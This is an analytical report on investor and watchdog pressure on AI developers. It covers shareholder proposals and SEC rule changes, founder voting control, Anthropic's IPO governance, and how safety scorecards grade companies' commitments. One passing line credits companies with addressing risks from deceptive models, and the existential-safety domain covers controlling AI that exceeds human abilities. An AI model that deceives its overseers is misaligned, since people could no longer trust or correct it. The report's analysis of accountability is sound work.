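Unlike boycotters, shareholders have a formal way to make demands. Under US securities rules, they can make a company send their demand to every other investor and count the votes for it. But the votes rarely bind the company, the rules penalise very specific demands, and founders control more than half the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic.

### How a shareholder proposal works

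Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, lets a qualifying shareholder require a company to include a proposal in its proxy statement, at the company's expense. The proxy statement sets out what investors will vote on at the annual meeting. To qualify, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Narrow Three Substantive Exclusions In The Shareholder Proposal Rule* reports that since 2020 each person can submit only one proposal per meeting, and small investors can't combine their holdings to qualify.

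A proposal can be up to 500 words long. Investors vote on its "resolved" clause, and the rest is supporting argument. The clause nearly always requests something rather than ordering it, because state law generally gives a company's board the authority to run it. The vote is therefore advisory. A board can ignore even a majority vote, though directors who do so may lose votes when they next stand for election.

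A company may exclude a shareholder proposal if a previous proposal on the same subject won too few votes. This rule applies if investors have voted on the subject in the past five years, and most recently in the past three. To avoid exclusion, the most recent proposal must have won at least 5 per cent of the votes if investors have voted on the subject once, 15 per cent if they have voted twice, and 25 per cent if they have voted three or more times.

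Companies can exclude proposals on other grounds. Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, counted 13 grounds in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*. For example, a company can leave out a proposal that it has already substantially implemented or one that duplicates another on the ballot. It can also exclude a proposal about its ordinary business, which includes any attempt to micromanage the company. The SEC said in 1998 that a proposal may micromanage if it involves intricate detail or imposes specific deadlines or methods for carrying out complex policies.

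Those features are also much of what makes a demand checkable. Suppose a shareholder filed the testing agreement set out earlier, with its limit of 100 employees, its five-point trigger for a full set of tests and its 30-day deadline for complaints. The company could argue that investors aren't in a position to choose such numbers, and would have a good chance of keeping the proposal off the ballot. A proposal that only asked the company to "test models properly before release" would be harder to attack as micromanagement, but it would also be much less useful.

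A shareholder can partly avoid this problem by specifying what the company must publish and letting it decide how to act. The resolved clause could request an annual list of every general-purpose model the company had released, with the date the public first got access and the name of any outside organisation that had tested the model by that date. The company could test however it liked, but anyone could check whether it had published the list. It might still call the request micromanagement, since the exclusion also applies to reports, but the argument would be weaker.

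### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal sent its reasons to the SEC's staff, who told it informally whether they agreed. According to Mondaq's *From No-Action To No Response* (2026), the staff announced in November 2025 that they would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after the government shutdown. A company could instead declare that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, and the staff would send a letter saying they didn't object, without judging that basis.

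Amazon seems to have benefited. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed with Amazon about five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

Other companies were more cautious. Alphabet sought to exclude one proposal in 2026 and Meta none. Among the 3,000 or so large US companies covered by Mondaq's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-action Relief Process* (2026), exclusion notices fell by 53.7 per cent, and the share of proposals that reached a vote rose from 58.4 to 63.9 per cent. According to the article, this was because many companies didn't want to rely on an argument the staff had never accepted. Shareholders also sued six companies for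 excluding proposals. Three settled, and two of those agreed to put the proposals on the ballot. But an investor with $2,000 of shares can't easily pay for a lawsuit against Amazon, whereas the staff's review was cheap for both sides.

In August 2026 the staff stopped responding altogether. A month later the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) quotes the SEC's argument that the rule's age does not justify it, because "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority."

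If the SEC rescinds its shareholder proposal rule, a company would have to include shareholders' proposals in its voting papers only where state law or its own charter or bylaws require it. Otherwise, shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to send their own voting papers to other investors, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. Campaigners would lose bargaining power as well as votes, because some companies make concessions to get a proposal withdrawn. The SEC considers that bargaining power a flaw in the rule. Small shareholders would lose much more than large pension funds, which would still have options such as opposing directors, suing or dealing with the company privately.

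### What two Alphabet proposals would have required

In 2025 and 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked Alphabet to report on the data it uses for AI. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces the resolved clause, under which Alphabet would assess the risks to its business and to "public welfare" from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing, training and deploying AI. It would also describe how it reduces those risks and measures whether its efforts work. The report would be due within a year of the shareholder meeting and then annually.

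This demand is fairly complete for a shareholder proposal, because it specifies who must act, what they must publish and by when. But Alphabet could satisfy it with a very weak report. It could write that improper data use might lead to lawsuits and loss of trust, that its AI Principles reduce the risk, and that internal reviews have found these principles effective. Such a report would cover every item in the clause without revealing where any of the data came from.

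Two exceptions would make this easier, because Alphabet could prepare the report "at reasonable cost" and omit "proprietary or legally privileged information". These exceptions are reasonable, since few investors want a company to publish trade secrets or legal advice. But an AI developer may well consider its list of data sources proprietary, and outsiders would want that list more than any other evidence. Alphabet would also decide what counts as "unethical or improper". In a stronger version, shareholders could ask what share of the training data Alphabet had licensed, copied from public websites or taken from its own users, and how many people had asked it to leave their data out. Alphabet could publish those figures without identifying its sources.

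The other proposal, which SHARE filed for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked Alphabet to give the board's audit committee formal oversight of AI development and of risks to human rights. The text, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, sets no deadline and doesn't require Alphabet to publish a report. Anyone could check whether the company had amended the committee's charter, but not whether the committee did anything afterwards. Its members would discuss with the full board only the matters they judged significant, so very little discussion could satisfy the proposal.

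Alphabet's board replied that its directors already had technical expertise and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The proposal probably didn't prompt the new committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, claims that it did so before the vote. SHARE complains in its supporting statement about changes that Alphabet made to the charters of both committees in October 2025, so it must have written the statement after the new committee existed. Earlier private talks could still have had an effect, but the proposal that investors voted on was written too late to have caused the change.

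### How investors voted

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The 2026 results varied widely:

| What shareholders asked for | Company | Support in 2026 | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | Environment |
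| A report on improper use of data for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | Privacy and legal risk |
| The same report | Meta | 10.2% | Privacy and legal risk |
| A report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | Harm to the public |
| Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | Governance |
| A report on water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | Environment |
| A worker-oriented advisory council on AI | Amazon | 0.001% | Governance |

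Only the misinformation proposal is mainly about harm that an AI model's output could do to the public. None of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's ballot asked whether the company had tested its models before release or followed its own safety framework. Campaigners can therefore learn little from these votes about how investors would respond to a well-drafted safety demand.

Support for repeated proposals barely moved between 2025 and 2026, so the fall in the average doesn't necessarily mean that investors changed their minds. The data proposal went from 12.4 to 12.3 per cent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent at Meta, and Amazon's emissions proposal went from 20.1 to 18.4 per cent. Most of the fall in 2026 probably came from new, unpopular proposals, since the number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time. If any of the seven proposals that Amazon kept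 off its ballot were popular ones about AI, their absence would also have lowered the average. The much larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain.

Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the shareholder has identified a clear problem and offered a sensible solution. It suggests that some investors opposed the Alphabet oversight proposal because audit committees already have too much to do. Alphabet's board responded to most of the AI proposals by saying that its existing policies and reports covered the subject.

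Shareholder activists put more of the blame on the companies' structure. SOC Investment Group, a labour-linked investor group, accuses technology executives on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* of using super-voting shares, "pliant boards" and limits on lawsuits to avoid accountability. A low vote also doesn't prove that the activists were wrong about the risk. Meta resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

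Founder control helps explain why support is low at Alphabet and Meta, but not why it fell, because the founders had their extra votes in all three years. It also does not explain why, on the same Alphabet ballot, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31 per cent while the oversight proposal won less than 4 per cent. Glass Lewis's explanation fits that difference better.

Advice from firms like Glass Lewis may matter too. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that proposals on social issues averaged 34 per cent support when ISS, another adviser, recommended them and 10 per cent when it didn't. Investors may follow ISS, or ISS may favour proposals investors would have supported anyway.

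### How much support do founders hide?

Meta and Alphabet each have a class of shares with ten votes per share, held mostly by their founders. Meta's founder controls 60.8 per cent of the company's votes, so a proposal he opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

A campaign can estimate how many of the other shareholders' votes it won:

support outside the founder's bloc = total support ÷ (1 − founder's share of the votes)

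The data proposal won 10.2 per cent of the vote at Meta. If every shareholder voted and the founder voted against, all of that support came from the other 39.2 per cent of votes, so about 26 per cent of the outside vote backed the proposal. This is still a clear defeat, but a board would find it harder to dismiss about a quarter of the outside vote than a tenth of the total.

The true figure may be different, mainly because some shareholders don't vote. Suppose the founder cast all their votes but the other shareholders cast only 80 per cent of theirs. For every 100 possible votes, the founder would cast 60.8 and the others 31.4, a total of 92.2. The proposal's 10.2 per cent would then be 9.4 votes, or 30 per cent of the outside vote. Employees and directors may also tend to side with management, which would make support among independent investors higher still. But if the founder abstained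 or backed the proposal, the calculation would overstate outside support.

The estimate for Alphabet depends heavily on these assumptions. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7 per cent of the votes, so the simple formula turns 12.2 per cent support for the data proposal into about 26 per cent among other shareholders. Counting only votes cast raises this to 31 per cent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gets 38 per cent by also removing other people's ten-vote shares. It calls this method conservative, but the method gives the highest possible estimate of support among the remaining shareholders because it assumes that every holder of those ten-vote shares opposed the proposal.

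The companies could settle the matter by publishing vote results for each class of share. Shareholders at Meta proposed this in 2026, and Glass Lewis reports that the proposal got near-majority support, evidently not counting the founder's votes. The demand is clear because Meta either publishes the breakdown or doesn't.

Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. If all the ten-vote shares are voted against a proposal at Alphabet, it needs about 46 per cent of the remaining votes to reach 15 per cent overall, and about 77 per cent to reach 25 per cent. The data proposal has gone to a vote at least twice and is still below 15 per cent, so Alphabet may exclude a similar one in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reaches the opposite conclusion because it applies the 15 per cent threshold only after three years.

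The resolution about governments' use of Google's technology did badly even with these adjustments, although the sovereign wealth fund supported it. It won 6 per cent of the total vote and, on the most generous assumptions, 18.5 per cent of the outside vote.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Each public share carries one vote, but together these shares hold only 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals. A single special share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders control, carries the other 50.1 per cent. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how to vote it. If a proposal won 26 per cent of the outside vote, as the data proposal at Meta did, the official result would be 13 per cent.

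Shareholders can't easily replace Anthropic's directors either. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic argues that this arrangement protects its mission from investors who want quick profits. In its prospectus, the company describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The argument is serious, because ordinary shareholders might well try to stop Anthropic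 if it wanted to hold back a dangerous model for six months.

But the arrangement also protects the founders from investors who want more caution. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Zvi concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

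An ordinary investor can do little if the trust fails to do its job. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the eligible votes for a year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion. The exact cost would differ because some shares don't count towards the 10 per cent, but hardly any pension fund could afford it.

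### Demands before the flotation

Investors have more influence before a company goes public, when it still needs their money. Several groups tried to use this influence, but they wanted different things.

SOC Investment Group was mainly concerned with governance and returns. In October it wrote to Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan, three of the banks arranging the sale, urging them to postpone it. On 10 November it advised prospective investors to be cautious. It mentions that AI may pose existential risks, but presents its work on flotations as a critique of the companies' operations and governance. Anthropic could have given the public more votes and published better accounts without making its models safer.

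In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its IPO until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. More than 80 researchers, executives and academics later signed a statement that called Anthropic reckless for trying to build AI that improves itself while warning about the dangers, UA.News reported in *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*.

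The requests for a delay clearly failed, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It's much less clear what would have satisfied Levine. He wanted the company to "fully address" the risks, and people could argue for years about whether it had. He could instead have asked for one outside test report on each current model, or for a published rule on who can stop a release and who can overrule them.

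Levine also had little money at stake. The pension funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, out of more than $325 billion in assets. That exposure will grow now that Anthropic is public, because the funds track a stock index and will buy Anthropic's shares automatically once the company joins the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. But because those purchases are automatic, the funds can't credibly threaten to withhold them.

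Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, and record who overrides a pause and why. Anthropic's shareholders could turn this into a specific safety demand by requesting an annual count of pauses and overrides, with the reasons for each. The report would show whether anyone had ever used the power to stop a release, though it wouldn't prove that the decisions were right.

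### The 2027 proposals and OpenAI

On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group announced proposals for the 2027 shareholder meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC wants each company to report how much revenue its AI products generate and how much they would need to generate for a competitive return on what it has spent. These demands concern financial returns, but they are easier to check than most safety demands because readers can see whether a report contains the two figures. The companies would still have to decide which revenue counts as AI revenue. Any of the four may try to exclude the proposal, and the SEC's staff will no longer review its reasons.

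OpenAI has also filed to go public, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that the company is considering a listing in 2027. Sam Altman said OpenAI had delayed its IPO to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This is OpenAI's own account, and it may have had other reasons for waiting. The claim would be easier to assess if OpenAI published a list of what it intended to fix before selling shares.

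Shareholders probably won't control OpenAI's board either if the company goes public. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove every director, Stokel-Walker reports. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release under an agreement with California's attorney general.

Prospective investors could still ask OpenAI to describe its safety procedures precisely in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, describes how an internal team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so a description there has more legal force than the same words in a blog post. But they would have to show that the statement was false when the company sold the shares. If OpenAI described its procedures accurately and dropped them a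 year later, such a lawsuit would probably fail.

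## How do scorecards grade AI companies on their promises?

Scorecards save investors and customers from reading twelve safety frameworks before they decide how to vote or which chatbot to buy, but the same company can get very different marks. Anthropic scored 80 per cent in a study of the White House commitments, 34 per cent in a study of safety frameworks and a C+ from a panel of experts. These results can all be right because the graders assessed different things. Those in the White House study looked for published evidence that Anthropic had kept its promises, while those in the framework study judged how much its safety framework committed it to. The experts gave a broader opinion that also covered its conduct.

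### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the White House commitments. They split the seventh commitment, on societal risks, into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Other commitments produced two to seven indicators each.

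They then checked all 16 signatories against all 30 indicators, making 480 decisions. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

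OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 4 points (13 per cent). Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero.

The study's average score across all commitments is 52 per cent on the conference's web page, 53 per cent in the full version and 54 per cent in the abstract of the conference paper. The 16 published scores add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5 per cent. The body of the paper has 53.3 per cent, which would be correct if Adobe had 15 points, but the detailed results give Adobe 11. The researchers may have corrected Adobe's score and forgotten to update the average.

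The full version, last revised on 24 September 2025, is the best one to cite because it includes the reasons for individual scores. Its headline average of 53 per cent is close enough. For model weights, the right figure is the 17 per cent in the abstract, not the 22.9 per cent given later in the paper. Eleven of the 16 companies got none of the three points available to each, and no company got all three. The other five could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent, which is below 22.9 per cent.

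### How Amazon got 67 per cent

Amazon's result shows how the points add up:

| Commitment | Amazon's points | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Sharing information about risks | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Securing model weights | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% |
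| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Total | 20 of 30 | 67% |

Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than twice the weight of securing model weights, with three. This helps Amazon, which did well on public reporting. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, Amazon's score would fall from 67 to 61 per cent and OpenAI's would rise from 83 to 85, widening the gap between them from 17 to 24 percentage points.

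Equal weighting also makes easy points count as much as hard ones. Every company got a point for describing what its models can do, which is useful advertising, but only Anthropic got the point for having a programme to detect insider threats.

Wang and colleagues gave eight companies all four watermarking points by default because they didn't make audio or image models. Without those 32 points, the average for all companies would be 49 per cent. Amazon also got one point by default because its flagship Nova models don't produce audio.

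Amazon may also have lost a point by mistake. The researchers gave it no points for external red-teaming because they found "no relevant evidence", but they noted under another indicator that Amazon reports using external red teams. One more point would raise Amazon's score to 70 per cent and break its tie with Meta. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the researchers published their reasoning.

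### Grading the promises themselves

A company can score well on the White House commitments because they require so little. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, instead assessed the strength of companies' promises. In December 2025 they scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

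The researchers gave partial credit. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent on whether its framework puts a senior executive in charge of risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The median was zero. The researchers published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 decisions.

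Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers then imagined a company that copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × best score that any company achieved)

This imaginary company would score 54 per cent. It would do much better in some areas than in others:

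| Area | Median company | Best practice of every peer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

Most companies could improve a lot by copying existing practices, since a company that adopted the best of them would score three times the median. The easiest gains are in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. Improving risk thresholds is harder because all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, so there was little good practice to copy.

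A ceiling of 54 per cent also means that the industry's combined promises cover only about half of what the researchers wanted. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since aviation had decades to develop its rules. It's still reasonable to hold a potentially catastrophic technology to a high standard. But a score of 18 per cent measures how close a framework comes to an ideal, so a campaign would be wrong to claim that it shows the typical company keeps 18 per cent of its promises.

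### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

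Some of these indicators are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the company signed the EU's code of practice, while others are broad topics, such as the military use of its AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, safety benchmarks, journalism and other organisations' assessments. It also sent every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned.

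The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage in the institute's report gives it that grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C for OpenAI.

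Experts can judge how well a company did its work, which yes-or-no scoring doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon a point for reporting that it had evaluated its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a careless evaluation could have earned the same point as a thorough one. A reviewer for the Index, however, could complain of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and lower the company's grade.

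Outsiders can't work out how the expert reviewers reached a grade, because the reviewers used no fixed weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Reviewers also interpreted missing evidence differently. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

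Changes between editions are hard to interpret for similar reasons. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C. In the meantime, Trager joined the panel and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's conduct may have worsened, but the new indicators or the new reviewer could also have lowered its grade.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the sixteen original signatories' frameworks were due. It reported that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component" of the promise. That could mean they broke all of it or only part of it. For Meta it must mean only part, because the company had published a framework by then. The Midas Project also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing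 serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

The tracker grades each company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the grades as one opinionated view of the policies as written and, where he had evidence, of how companies had carried them out. A poor grade could therefore mean a weak promise or a broken one. METR avoided this ambiguity by listing only which companies had published a framework. METR listed xAI because it had published a draft, but the Midas Project counted xAI among the companies that fell short.

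Johnston planned to keep the tracker up to date but may not have done so. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since February 2025, so the verdicts from that month are too old to show companies' current policies. They are still useful as a record of who had met the original deadline.

### One company, several grades

Four companies appear in both the White House study and the Index:

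| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Index overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− | D− | D+ |

Some of the differences are due to timing, since the evidence for the Index ended 17 months later. OpenAI also led Anthropic by a single point in the White House study, so correcting one scoring mistake could leave them tied.

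Meta's results show more clearly how the scorecards differ. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, though they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit any constructive step, whatever else the company did. The Index reviewers considered the harm children had suffered as well as constructive steps. One called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding.

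A company can publish a fair amount about its models and still promise very little about catastrophic risk. Cohere scored 43 per cent in the White House study, ahead of six other companies, but Stelling and colleagues gave its framework the lowest score of the twelve.

Two graders can also give the same kind of document very different marks. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34 per cent, while the Index reviewers gave a later version a B−. The reviewers didn't have to use SaferAI's scoring, but they did use its list of indicators and some of its evidence. When both scorecards rank Anthropic's framework first, they don't independently confirm that it is the best.

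### Does silence mean failure?

In the White House study, a company that acted without disclosing it got a zero, as did a company that did nothing. Only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero on the others doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that companies which make a famous public promise and say they support transparency should show how they kept it. They also argue that using only companies' own documents is fair because each company controls its score.

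This is a good reason to grade disclosure, but not to treat the score as a measure of conduct. Amazon missed ten points. The researchers found something relevant but judged it insufficient for four of them, and found no evidence that met the indicator for the other six. If Amazon did all six things without publishing them, counting them would raise its score from 67 to 87 per cent. A scorecard could report both numbers to show readers how much of a low score could be due to non-disclosure.

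Companies' own claims don't always show that they kept a commitment. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme that pays people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. Its grades may therefore be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for a careless one with a good communications team.

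Security is the strongest reason for a company to withhold information, since a detailed description of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of their three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats by indicating that it had a programme for them, which would be of little use to a thief. But this doesn't show that every company could safely publish everything the researchers wanted.

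The institute left the protection of model weights out of its Index because companies rarely disclose how they protect them. That's fairer to a company that keeps its good security secret, but it also means a company with terrible security isn't marked down for it.

### Graders who campaign

The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both want companies to change, and their publicity is openly critical of them. When the July grades came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in a statement quoted by Axios that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff".

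The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could do neither and still test its models carefully.

The Future of Life Institute answers that independent experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, assign the grades, and that it publishes the evidence they saw. These are real safeguards, though the institute still picks the experts and the questions. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that advocates AI regulation.

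The two questionable indicators probably don't matter much, because they are only two of the ten in information sharing, which is one of six domains. If reviewers weighted a domain's indicators equally, the pair would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade. Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. So the institute's views may have made its grades harsher, but they don't seem to explain which companies ranked highest.

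The choice of weights matters more. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the Index, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Anthropic's other letter grades average 2.8, a B−. Someone who thinks existential risk is far-fetched would prefer that grade, while someone who thinks it outweighs everything else would give Anthropic a D+. Neither weighting is neutral, so graders should publish enough detail for readers to apply their own. Readers can reweight every indicator in the White House study, but only whole domains in the Index.

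### Writing for the rubric

Companies graded on their documents may respond by improving the documents. In the White House study, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it named the team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Another company could probably earn the point by adding a well-written paragraph, even if its team had never stopped a release.

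The framework study is even more open to this, because a company could quickly score three times the median by copying the best clause from each of its peers. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that a documented commitment may not reflect actual practice.

A company that copies a clause to please a grader may still have to obey it later. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. The same fine gives companies a reason to write vague clauses that they can't easily violate. Graders can discourage this by giving little credit for phrases such as "may consider".

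### Have scores changed what companies do?

There is little direct evidence that scorecards have changed how AI companies behave. As a reason to grade companies, Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators, but this is not a finding of their own. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an older index that rated technology companies on users' rights. Its author interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. That makes an index useful to campaigners, but it doesn't show that companies changed because of it.

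Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index in July 2026 after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Legal deadlines could explain the new framework at least as well as a desire for a better grade. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the US and Europe. Other companies regressed despite the grades. Reviewers criticised all four leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

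The survey has had a more visible effect, because companies answered questions they might otherwise have ignored. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by the July Index, but the reviewers could still assess parts of Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements from survey answers and related documents. The institute publishes the survey responses in full, so employees can compare what their company told the graders with what happens when someone reports a problem.

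## How can outsiders check a safety claim?

Scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so somebody has to verify those statements. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the company making it doesn't fully control. Anyone can do a little of this by questioning a public chatbot. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began letting outside researchers work inside their offices, on terms the companies had a large part in setting.

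### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a developer announces that it has tested its new model for biological risks and that the model is safe to release. This announcement contains four claims: the developer ran a test, the model passed it, the safeguards work when people use the model, and the remaining risk is acceptable.

To show that it ran a test, the company needs a dated record of who ran it, how many attempts they made, and which version of the model they tested. The version matters because a company could retrain a model after testing it and release the retrained version without testing it again.

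To show that the model passed, the company also needs the results and a pass mark that it set before seeing them. Otherwise it could call almost any score a pass. Outsiders also need to know how hard the testers tried.

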